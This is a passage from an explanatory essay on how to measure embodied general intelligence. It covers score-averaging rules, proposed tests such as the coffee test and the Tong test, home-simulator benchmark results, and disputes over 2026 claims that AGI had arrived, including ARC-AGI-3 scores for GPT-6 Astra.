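People will want a single number, so it matters how the tester calculates it. If agent A scores 90 on physical tasks, 90 on social tasks and 30 on practical tasks, while agent B scores 70 on each, both average 70, even though A is much weaker on practical tasks.

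| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | View of generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 70 | A strength makes up fully for a weakness |
| Geometric mean | 62 | 70 | A strength makes up for only part of a weakness |
| Minimum | 30 | 70 | An agent is only as general as its weakest ability |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. It rises more when an agent improves a low score than when it improves a high score by the same amount. If A raised its practical score from 30 to 40, its geometric mean would rise from 62 to 69. If it raised its physical score from 90 to 100 instead, the geometric mean would rise only to 65. The arithmetic mean would be 73 in both cases.

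The right rule depends on how the tasks use the abilities. If the scores are success rates, each job needs only one ability, and the three kinds of job are equally common, the arithmetic mean is the share of jobs that the agent will finish, so A and B are equally good. If every job needs all three abilities and they succeed or fail independently, A will finish 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 24 percent of jobs, and B will finish 34 percent. The geometric mean ranks agents in the same order as that product. The minimum suits somebody who doesn't know which kind of job will come next and wants to know the worst to expect. Clearing up the broken cup with a child in the room needs all three abilities at once, so the geometric mean is a better guide than the arithmetic mean for much of the work in the flat.

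Weights and pass marks can also reverse the ranking. If a tenth of the jobs are practical and the rest are split evenly between the other two abilities, A's weighted arithmetic mean is 84, above B's 70. If half are practical, A's mean falls to 60, below B's. A passes two of the three abilities whether the pass mark for each is 60 or 80, while B passes all three at 60 and none at 80.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies this reasoning to the ten scores. His main criticism of *A Definition of AGI* is that its total lets excellent mathematics hide a missing memory. He uses a family of averages,

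$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where the *s*<sub>i</sub> are the scores and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The arithmetic mean has *p* = 1, the geometric mean is the limit as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum is the limit as *p* falls towards minus infinity. Fourati's own measure is the average of *M*<sub>p</sub> over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. For agent A it comes to about 62.

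With figures from an earlier version of the definition, GPT-5 scores 58 under the arithmetic mean, 16 under the geometric mean and 24 on Fourati's measure. GPT-4 scores 27, 0 and 7, respectively. Fourati supports the lower figures by comparing them with results on hard reasoning tests. For example, GPT-5 Pro got about 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak support, because ARC-AGI-2 and Fourati's measure assess different things and their scores could be close by chance.

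The figure of 16 is also less reliable than it appears, because most of the apparent collapse comes from a value that Fourati chose rather than measured. GPT-5 scored 0 for storing memories, and the geometric mean of any list that includes a 0 is 0. To avoid this, Fourati replaced each 0 with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1 percent, which would still indicate a very poor memory, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39.

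Strict rules also depend heavily on how the tester groups the tasks. GPT-5 got 60 percent for auditory processing because it recognises speech well, although it scored 0 on rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. When Fourati took the geometric mean within that group, the 60 fell almost to 0. A tester who counted rhythm as a separate ability could bring the whole machine's score almost to 0 in the same way. But a household robot would be useful without a sense of rhythm, so a strict rule is fair only if every item on the list is essential. Fourati is right that the arithmetic mean hides serious gaps, but for a household robot, a minimum score on each essential ability would be easier to defend than any single average.

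### General, or only as general as people?

All this assumes that human ability is a sensible target. One objection is that people are specialists themselves. Much of the human brain processes signals from human senses, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether a person would score much higher on their measure than some learning programs. Chollet agrees that human intelligence is "highly specialized". People learn quickly partly because they are born expecting objects to persist and other creatures to have goals. Those expectations help in a kitchen but would get in the way in a simulated world where things vanished whenever something covered them. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". If even people are not general in an absolute sense, "general" in AGI means something like "as broad as human ability".

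Chollet accepts the premise but still thinks that researchers should measure machines against people. He argues that any measure needs a stated range of tasks, and that the tasks that matter to people are the only range we can meaningfully assess at present. This is a good reply, especially for embodied AGI, because a tester can list what people do at home, record how often they do it, and have both people and robots try a sample. Nobody can do that for all computable environments. A machine measured this way gets no credit for abilities that people lack, such as hearing a gas leak too faint for human ears, but a tester can report those separately.

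"As broad as ours" doesn't specify whose breadth the machine has to match. No single person can do everything people can do. The woman may be unable to repair her boiler, and her father may never have used the washing machine. A robot that had to match the best person at every task would need to be far broader than any human, while one that had to match a six-year-old wouldn't need to be able to repair the boiler. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult as its standard, which makes sense for a test of history and calculus. For cleaning a kitchen, an ordinary adult who has never seen the flat before would be a fairer comparison.

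## Which tests of embodied general intelligence have been proposed?

Some researchers have proposed a single task that they think only a general machine could do, to avoid choosing a range of tasks, weights and a pass mark. One such task is making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, because a robot that can do this can probably do much else. Other researchers want a machine to pass for a person or an animal, or to handle thousands of computer-generated tasks in a simulated home.

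### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

The coffee test began as a prediction by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who said in an interview that people would never see a robot make a cup of coffee. He argued that nobody can program this skill, because people learn it by watching others. In July 2007 a blogger at Charcoal Design discussed the interview and replied that the obstacle is our ignorance of how we do such things. People can't explain how they walk, for example, so they can't write instructions for a walking robot, but a robot could follow the instructions once somebody had worked them out.

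Wozniak has also posed the idea as a challenge. Assembly Magazine reports that he wanted a robot that could walk into his Silicon Valley house and "brew a perfect cup of coffee", and that he thought some 15-year-old inventor should make this their goal.

In 2012 a group of AGI researchers including Goertzel turned this into a test with rules. The robot starts at the front door of a house whose owner has no connection with the robot's developers. It has to knock, explain why it has come, find the kitchen and the coffee, make a cup the way the owner likes it, and serve it in another room. It may ask the owner questions, but nobody may help it physically. These rules make the test much harder than it sounds, because the robot needs social skills to get through the door and practical skills to work out what the buttons on an unfamiliar machine do.

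Robots have since made coffee under easier conditions. In January 2024, the company Figure showed its humanoid robot Figure 01 operating a Keurig machine, which brews a cup from a sealed pod. The robot had learned from videos of people doing the task, as Wozniak thought a robot might, although he was wrong that none would ever make coffee. But the pod held pre-measured coffee, and Figure 01 did not have to find the machine, the pods or a mug in an unfamiliar house.

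In 2025 researchers at the University of Edinburgh published ELLMER, a system in which a language model directs a robot arm. It took a conversational request, divided the job into steps, and used vision and force sensing to adjust its movements when the surroundings changed. However, the arm could not enter a house by itself, and the language model could consult a library of example movements that the researchers had prepared.

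Later that year Physical Intelligence reported that a robot had made espresso on a professional machine for 13 hours. The coffee test doesn't measure this kind of reliability, since one good cup is enough to pass. But the robot had practised on the equipment, and people had corrected its mistakes during training. None of the three robots that made coffee had to do it in a stranger's kitchen.

### Why a famous task becomes a worse test

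Passing a test can become weaker evidence of generality once the task is famous, because developers can build a system for it. Suppose a general robot would pass the coffee test 80 percent of the time, and a narrow robot in 2007 would have passed 2 percent of the time. A pass would then have been 40 times as likely from a general robot as from a narrow one. If companies train narrow robots on hundreds of kitchens until they pass 40 percent of the time, a pass is only twice as likely from a general robot, even though the rules haven't changed.

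In another proposed test of AGI, a robot sees the parts and instructions of an IKEA product and has to assemble it. Specialised robots have already assembled some IKEA furniture. In 2013 MIT's IkeaBot, a team of small robots, put together a Lack table in ten minutes. The system worked out the order of the steps from the shapes of the parts, but a Lack table is only a top with four legs, and the researchers had designed a special gripper for screwing the legs in. In 2018 a team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore used two robot arms to assemble the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes. The chair was harder than the table, but this time the researchers supplied the order of the steps. Both systems were well engineered, but neither could have done a different task such as making coffee.

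A tester could keep the product secret until the day of the test. A company then couldn't prepare its robot for that particular product, but it could still prepare it for furniture assembly in general, including screws, dowels and pictorial instructions.

### A degree or a job

Two other proposals are broad enough to make this sort of preparation difficult. Goertzel suggested that a robot enrol at a university, attend classes as other students do and earn a degree. The developers don't write the coursework, and the test lasts for years, so one lucky performance is not enough to pass.

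The main problem with the robot student test is that universities award most degrees for written work, which language models already do well. A robot could take a history degree and do little with its body except move between rooms and sit in seminars, whereas a nursing degree would require it to lift patients, change dressings and calm people down. Anyone using the test for embodied AGI would have to specify the subject.

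The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005. Machines have to do the jobs that people are ordinarily paid to do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. These jobs include a great deal of physical work, and a tester could choose from the lists of occupations that economists already keep.

However, a thousand specialised machines could do a thousand jobs without any of them being general. Nilsson saw this problem and favoured a single system that starts with some basic skills and can learn any of the jobs, much as a new employee would. With that condition, the employment test is the best of these early proposals. It would also take the most time, because testers would have to train one robot as a roofer, a cook and a receptionist and check its work in each job.

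### Passing for a person, or for a beaver

Turing's imitation game used only written messages, so it did not test whether a machine could do physical tasks such as sweeping a floor. In a version of the game that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, judges chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 and picked the model as the person 73 percent of the time.

Harnad, who had argued that words need a connection to the senses, proposed a stricter version of the Turing test around 1990. In his Total Turing Test, a robot has to do everything that people can do in the world of objects and other people, and people must not be able to tell the difference. It has to keep this up for a lifetime if necessary. Harnad reasoned that we never observe other people's minds directly and credit them with minds because of how they behave. If a robot behaved just as they do, we would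 have no more reason to doubt that it had a mind than to doubt that other people do.

The Total Turing Test covers everything that embodied AGI is supposed to do, but it also requires things that nobody needs from a household robot. A robot that picked up a hot pan without a cloth, or cleaned all night without getting tired, would reveal that it wasn't human and fail, even though it did part of the job better than a person. The test is also pass or fail, so it can't show whether this year's robot is closer to passing than last year's.

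Anthony Zador and a large group of neuroscientists and AI researchers proposed the embodied Turing test in 2023. The test starts with animals. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, or an artificial squirrel jump between trees, and each passes if people can't distinguish its behaviour from the real animal's. Zador and colleagues argue that animals share the abilities AI most lacks: moving about and using their bodies skilfully, coping with new situations, and doing all this on very little energy. Like Brooks, they argue from the order in which abilities evolved that the step from animal skills to human ones should be comparatively small.

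The embodied Turing test has an advantage over Harnad's because developers can start with simple animals and work up to more complex ones. It also gives them no reason to rely on language. Its weakness as a test of embodied AGI is that animals are specialists. An artificial beaver could pass the test perfectly and still not understand the grandfather when he told it to leave the kitchen alone.

### How the Tong test defines a task

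The Tong test, from researchers at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and Peking University, is meant to cover all of everyday life. Its name is the pronunciation of the Chinese character for "general". Peng and colleagues argue that a general machine must cope with situations nobody planned for, so testers should put the machine in constantly changing surroundings with both objects and people.

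They define a task *T* as a pair of sets,

$$T = (\phi_{\text{initial}}, \phi_{\text{target}}), \qquad \phi = \{s \mid f_i(s) = t_i,\ i = 1, \dots, k\}.$$

Here *s* is a complete state of the world, each function *f*<sub>i</sub> picks out one feature of it, and *t*<sub>i</sub> is the value that feature must have. Peng and colleagues give the example of filling a cup with water. The starting set contains every state in which the cup is empty, and the target set contains every state in which it is full. They use sets because the room will never be in exactly the same state twice, but the task is still the same if the light has changed or somebody has moved a chair.

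Some features are physical, such as where an object is. Others are social, meaning what somebody believes about the physical world, expressed as probabilities. In the flat, the broken cup on the floor is a physical feature, and the grandfather's belief that there is only a 5 percent chance of broken china on the floor is a social one. The robot changes the physical state when it sweeps up the pieces and the social state when it warns him. The same notation therefore covers housework and conversation.

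It also lets a computer generate tasks. The computer describes a room as a set of objects and relations whose properties can change, picks two possible arrangements, and gives the agent the task of turning one into the other. The number of tasks grows very quickly. If ten objects can each be in any of six places, there are 6<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 million, arrangements, and about 3.7 quadrillion pairs of starting and target arrangements.

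Most of these tasks would be nearly identical, though. A robot that could move any of the ten objects to any of the six places could do all of them, and it might still be unable to fold a towel. In *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this repetition in tasks that language models had written for simulated rooms. They looked for the largest group of tasks in which no two were too similar. This group contained an average of 31 percent of the tasks with a simple method, and 54 percent with their own method, in which an agent explores the room and new tasks come from what it finds.

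### Five features, and a cup at the edge of a table

Peng and colleagues say a test of AGI should look for five features: the ability to handle an unlimited range of tasks, to set itself tasks, to act on values that match people's, to understand causes, and to act through a body, which may be virtual. In a 2026 paper, however, they attribute only three features to the Tong test: unlimited tasks, self-generated tasks, and values that drive them.

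Most benchmarks give the agent an instruction, so they don't test whether it would notice by itself that something needs doing. Peng and colleagues imagine a household AI that comes across a crying baby, and ask whether it would ignore the baby because nobody had trained it for this. They also ask whether it would obey a small child who wanted sharp scissors to play with. The agent should respond to the baby without being asked and refuse the child's request.

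One proposed test of values puts the agent in a scene without giving it a goal. For example, a cup might stand dangerously close to the edge of a table. If the agent moves the cup somewhere safer, the tester takes this as a sign that it values safety.

Success with one cup is weak evidence of a value, because developers could train a robot to push cups away from edges whether or not anyone was in danger. A tester could vary the danger, with a knife on a low shelf in one scene and a pan handle sticking out from the cooker in the next. Scenes in which the agent should do nothing would be just as important, because a robot that kept tidying away things people had put down for a moment would do well in the cup scene but annoy the people it lived with.

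It is also unclear whose values the agent should have. Peng and colleagues want it to follow the values of human society rather than those of particular people or organisations. This is sensible for keeping scissors away from small children, but whether the robot should tidy the grandfather's desk without asking depends on his own preferences.

### A result in six levels

The Tong test has five dimensions of ability, plus a sixth for values. The five are vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning. Each of the six dimensions has five levels, which Peng and colleagues base on infant developmental milestones, the judgement of AI experts and the history of AI. The levels for values rise from survival needs to the good of a group.

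Every task has a level in each dimension it draws on. Cleaning a table, in their example, might need level 2 vision, level 3 motor skills, level 3 reasoning and level 2 values. An agent's level in a dimension is that of the hardest task it can complete, and the result is a list of six levels. Unlike an average, the list would show, for instance, that a machine reasons at level 5 but moves at level 1.

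The method has two weaknesses. If the agent fails to clean the table, the tester doesn't know whether its vision, hands or reasoning caused the failure. And because the hardest task an agent completes determines its level, one that sometimes does difficult jobs but often fails at easy ones gets the same result as a reliable one. A tester could fix the second problem by requiring a minimum success rate at every level up to the one awarded.

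### Can any number of tasks be enough?

Peng and colleagues also argue that no finite number of tasks makes a system general, because if *N* tasks don't amount to general intelligence, "then neither do *N* + 1 tasks".

This has the same form as an ancient puzzle about heaps. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems that no amount of sand is a heap. Heaps of sand exist, so the reasoning must contain a mistake, usually thought to be the assumption that a vague word needs a sharp boundary. "General" is also vague. A robot that can do a million varied household jobs is far more general than one that can do ten, even if nobody can say which additional job would make a robot general.

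The argument also seems to count against the Tong test itself. Peng and colleagues concede that nobody can run an infinite number of tasks, and propose a finite set that represents different combinations of abilities and values. Five levels in six dimensions can be combined in 5<sup>6</sup>, or 15,625, ways, so a test with even one task per combination would be very large.

Separating what generality is from how a tester detects it can resolve the contradiction. A general agent can do an unlimited range of tasks, but the tester has to infer this from a limited number. That inference works only if the tasks are a fair sample of the whole range and the developers don't know them beforehand. Peng and colleagues accept the second condition and say that testers must generate new scenes each time. The first is harder to meet, because an infinite range of tasks has no obvious fair sample until somebody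 decides how often each kind should come up.

### Seventeen models and eight tasks

The main published results come from a much smaller test, described in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The test gave 17 models eight kinds of task based on what children learn to do by age six. The models controlled a virtual girl in a simulated home. The table shows the highest score out of 100 that any model got on each kind of task, and the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best overall.

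| Task | What the model had to do | Highest score | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting gifts | Choose a present, for example for a sick friend | 69 (GPT-5) | 68 |
| Counting objects | Count the things or people that fit a description | 54 (o3) | 48 |
| Setting tables | Put a messy table in order | 29 (GPT-5) | 27 |
| Tidying rooms | Put stray objects where they belong | 23 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 23 |
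| Building blocks | Copy a shape from words or pictures | 13 (Doubao 1.5) | 10 |
| Preparing baggage | Pack for an occasion such as a picnic | 12 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 12 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | Arrange square pieces to match a picture | 8 (Grok 3) | 5 |
| Understanding buttons | Find out what each button in a room controls | 5 (Doubao 1.5) | 3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 24.53. Nearly 60 percent of its points came from two tasks, gifts and counting, which it could answer in words without handling anything. It averaged only about 13 on the other six. The models mostly failed at the same tasks, so taking the best model's score on each task raises the average only to 26.6.

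These scores are low even though the models had a lot of help. At each step, a model received three pictures of the room and a list of objects with their names, colours, positions and types. It then chose a ready-made command, such as one to walk to an object and pick it up, and the software moved the girl's arms and legs. Sun and colleagues also describe preset points in the simulator that line objects up automatically, for example when somebody puts a cup under a water dispenser.

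The test therefore didn't cover fine movement. A model could have scored 100 without knowing how hard to grip a pair of glasses. This also means that poor motor control can't explain the low scores. The models failed at deciding what to do and in what order, and at working out where things should go.

Some of the scores may still reflect the set-up more than the models. On the jigsaw, all 17 models scored between 4.5 and 8, and Llama 3.2, the weakest model overall, did slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A task that can't separate the strongest models from the weakest may be too hard, or there may be a problem with its pictures or commands. Zhang and colleagues also didn't make the eight tasks equally difficult, so an average of 24.53 has no clear meaning beyond this set of tasks.

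### What would a person score?

Zhang and colleagues assumed that people could do the tasks reliably and did not test anyone on them. The assumption is plausible for setting a table in a real dining room, but people have to learn a simulator's controls, and they make mistakes.

He and colleagues did measure people, on a different test that uses the same kind of simulated home. Seven people and eight models answered 848 questions, such as what an object was, whether it was in view and how many there were. On the leaderboard in BIGAI's *General Testing*, people average 74.74, o3 67.70 and GPT-5 60.76. Assuming a human score of 100 would have made the gap between people and o3 look more than four times as large.

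People were far better than the best model at naming objects, scoring 74 percent against 42 percent. But o3 scored 98 percent at counting objects reflected in mirrors, while people scored 83 percent. Many people had overlooked the word "mirror" and counted the real objects. Most of the scenes had no mirror, so the right answer was often zero, which favored a model that answered the question literally.

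Researchers have also scored people on some physical tasks in the simulator. Sun and colleagues had people and a trained program search cluttered rooms for balls of paper. People always found them all, while the program succeeded 60 percent of the time. In a crowd of 30 simulated pedestrians, people who steered a four-legged robot by keyboard scored 92.7 out of 100, and the better of two automatic planners scored 43.1. The programs were simple and not candidates for AGI, but the trials show that measuring a human baseline is practical. People could do the eight home tasks in the same way.

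In their 2026 paper, Peng and colleagues compared four models with six-year-olds on the eight kinds of task. They tested the models in the simulator but estimated the children's abilities from a survey of parents. Parents of children aged three to six rated how well their child could do 124 things, from "not at all" to "completely", and the researchers used 333 of the replies. The six-year-olds averaged above 50 out of 100 on every kind of task. Some models matched them at packing a suitcase, but the models did worse on the other seven.

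Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a parent's opinion of how well a child tidies up at home is hard to compare with a model's score in a simulator. They left out tasks that children learn to do but that are easy for machines, such as counting to ten, because these would reveal little about a machine's development. That is reasonable if the aim is to find weaknesses, but it makes the models look younger than they would on the full list, so the results can't support a claim like "this model has the mind of a three-year-old".

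The Tong test's designers say it rates their own system, TongTong, as equal to a child of three or four. TongTong is a digital girl developed at BIGAI and Peking University. The claim appears in the abstract of a talk in ICLR's *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, which gives no scores. An outside group would have to run TongTong and other agents on the same new tasks before anyone could rely on the comparison.

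### Results from newer models

The score of 24.53 is for models from 2025. At the end of November 2026, BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* still listed the same top five models, with the same scores, as the original study. GPT-6.2 Astra, which did best at ten different tasks with a simulated humanoid, was not in the top five.

Two other tests use the same simulator. In one, *S³IT* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an agent has to seat a group of simulated guests by interviewing them, exploring the room and working out a plan. One guest may want to be near the air conditioner, another may want to sit with classmates, and a third may have quarrelled with a colleague. The researchers first seat everybody at random and then derive the guests' wishes from that arrangement, so every puzzle has at least one solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro again did best, scoring 47.8 out of 100.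 It respected 86 percent of the conflicts between guests but met only 41 percent of the wishes that depended on the room. The models did clearly worse than people, mainly because they had difficulty with space.

The most recent results are in *EmbodiedCLBench*, for which Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.8-Flash in October. They took pictures and possible actions from the simulator in advance, and the agent chose an action from a list at each step. A basic task, such as putting a cup on a table, took at least 6 steps, and an advanced one took at least 12. The agents completed 43 to 59 percent of the basic tasks but only 3 to 12 percent of the advanced ones.

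Errors accumulating over longer tasks can't fully explain the drop from basic to advanced tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra, combined with OpenAI's Codex software, completed 55 percent of basic tasks. If an advanced task were just two basic tasks in a row, it should have completed about 30 percent of the advanced tasks, but it completed 11 percent. Part of the reason may be that the agents had only three spare steps, so a few detours were enough to make them fail.

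When the same agent first did two related basic tasks and kept a full record of them, its success on advanced tasks rose from 11 to 52 percent. The same model with the same kind of record reached only 16 percent with different software, called Hermes. Such a score therefore measures the model and its software together, and a low one may reflect the software more than the model. Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave their models no memory system or other aids, so their test measured what the models could do unaided, whereas a household would buy a complete robot.

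### Tools or measuring instruments?

Goertzel objected to the Tong test soon after it appeared. In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* (2023), he calls the test "fairly reasonable" but says it tests "human-capable AGI" and not AGI in general. He doubts that any single test could settle whether a machine is generally intelligent, because general intelligence has many dimensions and different systems will do well on different ones. He contrasts general intelligence with temperature and pressure, which anyone can measure accurately with the right instrument. He considers standard environments and tests useful as long as people treat them as "tools to play with".

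The first part of Goertzel's objection matters little here, because embodied AGI is by definition about matching people. His point about dimensions applies less to the Tong test, which reports six levels rather than a single verdict. In Goertzel's own robot student test, the robot either gets a degree or doesn't, so it is much closer to the single test he warns against.

Goertzel also compares intelligence with temperature. People built useful thermometers long before physicists could explain what temperature was, so a tester doesn't need a perfect definition of intelligence to start measuring it. But thermometers became instruments because different ones, properly made, gave the same reading, and tests of household tasks don't yet agree in this way. In the 2026 comparison with six-year-olds, the models scored around 30 for understanding buttons, and some scored above 50 for packing a suitcase.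 In the study of 17 models, which used the same eight kinds of task and included models from the same four families, no model scored above 5 for buttons or above 13 for packing. Goertzel is right to call these tests tools rather than instruments until two groups can test the same model on the same kind of task and get roughly the same score.

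## How can a claim that AGI has been reached be tested?

In September 2026 two technology executives said that AGI had arrived, but neither explained how to test the claim. OpenAI released its language model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on X. OpenAI had used Nvidia's chips to train the model.

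Brockman hedged his claim that AGI has arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left it "up to the reader to decide". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he guessed that most people's threshold for AGI lay between the previous model and the next one.

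Huang made his claim without qualification, but his definition of AGI seems to have changed. In March, according to Fortune (2026), the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, adding that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. By that definition, AGI had already existed for at least five months when Astra came out. Huang gave no definition in September, so nobody can tell what he thought the new model had added.

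A week after the release, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. Several involve physical work, including the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, and benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars. But the Astra results it quotes come from mathematics, puzzle games, exam questions and computer work, and it notes that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the proposed dimensions. Even for Turing's imitation game, it relies on results from earlier GPT models.

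This gap matters only if AGI includes physical jobs as well as mental work, which is one way to read OpenAI's charter.

### The replies

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive (Fortune, September 2026). *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues more generally that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

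Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such failure would refute a claim that the model matches every human cognitive ability. However, adults fail at trivial things too, as many did on the questions about mirrors, so a fair definition has to allow some failures and specify how many.

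Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised another of OpenAI's definitions, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". She asked which humans it referred to, what the systems had to be smarter at, and which tools and memory they could use. Answers to these questions would define much of a test for AGI.

Walsh also thought that OpenAI needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors had valued it at more than $852 billion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while suggesting that it was "sort of" here. A financial interest in the claim is a good reason to have it checked by someone other than the people making it, though it doesn't mean that Brockman or Huang was wrong.

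### Why one model got two scores

The benchmark people cited most for Astra was ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent for the same model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher score.

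The difference came mainly from the software that connected Astra to the games. The standard set-up carried forward only the notes the model wrote, while the other also kept its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The table shows four of the six levels of reasoning effort that ARC Prize tried.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up (%) | Reasoning kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
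| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. Prompt optimisation explains this gap poorly, since the better set-up mostly let the model retain its earlier reasoning.

OpenAI had argued in July that the standard set-up was unfair. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the software discarded the reasoning of the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out each game afresh. With the two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. ARC Prize defends the standard set-up, saying that it treats every company's model alike and that a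 future AGI should be able to cope with it.

Both scores are useful, but they belong to different systems, and the higher one is closer to what a customer would get. Astra's own contribution to that score is less clear. The Strands Agents project reports that its software raised the score of another model, Anthropic's Opus 5, from 30.16 to 99.95 percent. If that result is correct, a weaker model with suitable software can match Astra on these games.

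The human standard needs the same care. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all the games. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by only the players who finished that level. Astra, at maximum effort and with its reasoning kept, used fewer actions than this on 96 percent of levels. But the benchmark's score also depends on the number of actions, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored only 48 percent on the public games. Astra's score of 62.7 percent would therefore seem well below human performance if compared with 100 percent, but above it if compared with 48 percent.

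ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The games also show how quickly a benchmark can stop being informative. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that both models scored below 0.5%.

### Criteria that people wrote down in advance

Some people have committed to a standard before seeing the results. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage agree on ten tasks and a panel of judges. If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game, writing legal briefs without invented cases and turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

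None of the ten tasks in the bet is physical. One of the five criteria for AGI that Marcus proposed in 2022 was working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, but this was not included in the bet. The bet also refers to "AI systems" in the plural, so several specialised programs might be able to win it together. A forecast by Marcus quoted in *2025 in AI predictions* was stricter, because it referred to what a "single system" would solve.

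Forrester fairly objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Three of the ten are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. The other seven are not enough to win, so an AI would have to do at least one thing that hardly any person can do. However, some of the bet's criteria came from an essay about matching leading humans, so it was never purely a test of ordinary human ability.

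The forecasting website Metaculus has a long-running question about when somebody will announce the first general AI system, and its criteria include a physical task. A single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on exam and programming questions, and assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from the instructions. But it only has to assemble the model once. A robot that succeeds on average once in 20 attempts would have a 64 percent chance of at least one success if its maker let it try 20 times.

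In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI test. A judge designs several days of work that the machine has not seen, such as training as a call centre operator and then taking calls. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person who gets the same training. Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, wants to stop companies from claiming AGI by setting a low standard. The judge chooses the work because developers tune their models to published test sets. A test of robots should also compare the machine with a skilled person and let a judge choose the work. However, Ng's test covers only work done through a computer, and he does not specify how many jobs the machine must do or how closely it must match the person's performance.

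For a while, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft also required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel's decision would affect, among other things, how long OpenAI shared its revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft (2025) announced the agreement in October of that year but did not name the panel's members or give the definition of AGI they would use.

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a press report that an earlier agreement between the two companies had defined AGI by profit. OpenAI would reach it when its systems could earn its first investors the maximum they were owed, about $100 billion. Accountants could check this, but it would not show that the systems were general, because a narrow product can also be very profitable.

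The arrangement changed again in April 2026, before Astra came out, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention the panel, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. When Brockman spoke in September, apparently no contract required OpenAI to have anyone verify what he said.

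### Naming the system and the tasks

Suppose the maker of the robot in the flat announces that it has achieved embodied AGI. To make this claim testable, the maker must first specify the system's model version, the software around it, the settings, the robot's body, hands and sensors, and any computers elsewhere that it relies on. The maker must then keep all of these fixed until the test is over. The robot may learn during the test where the dustpan is kept, but engineers may not give it a better gripper.

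Without this rule, a company can credit one system with what another has done. Within days of the statements about AGI, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, while Astra was used to put it into formal language and verify it.

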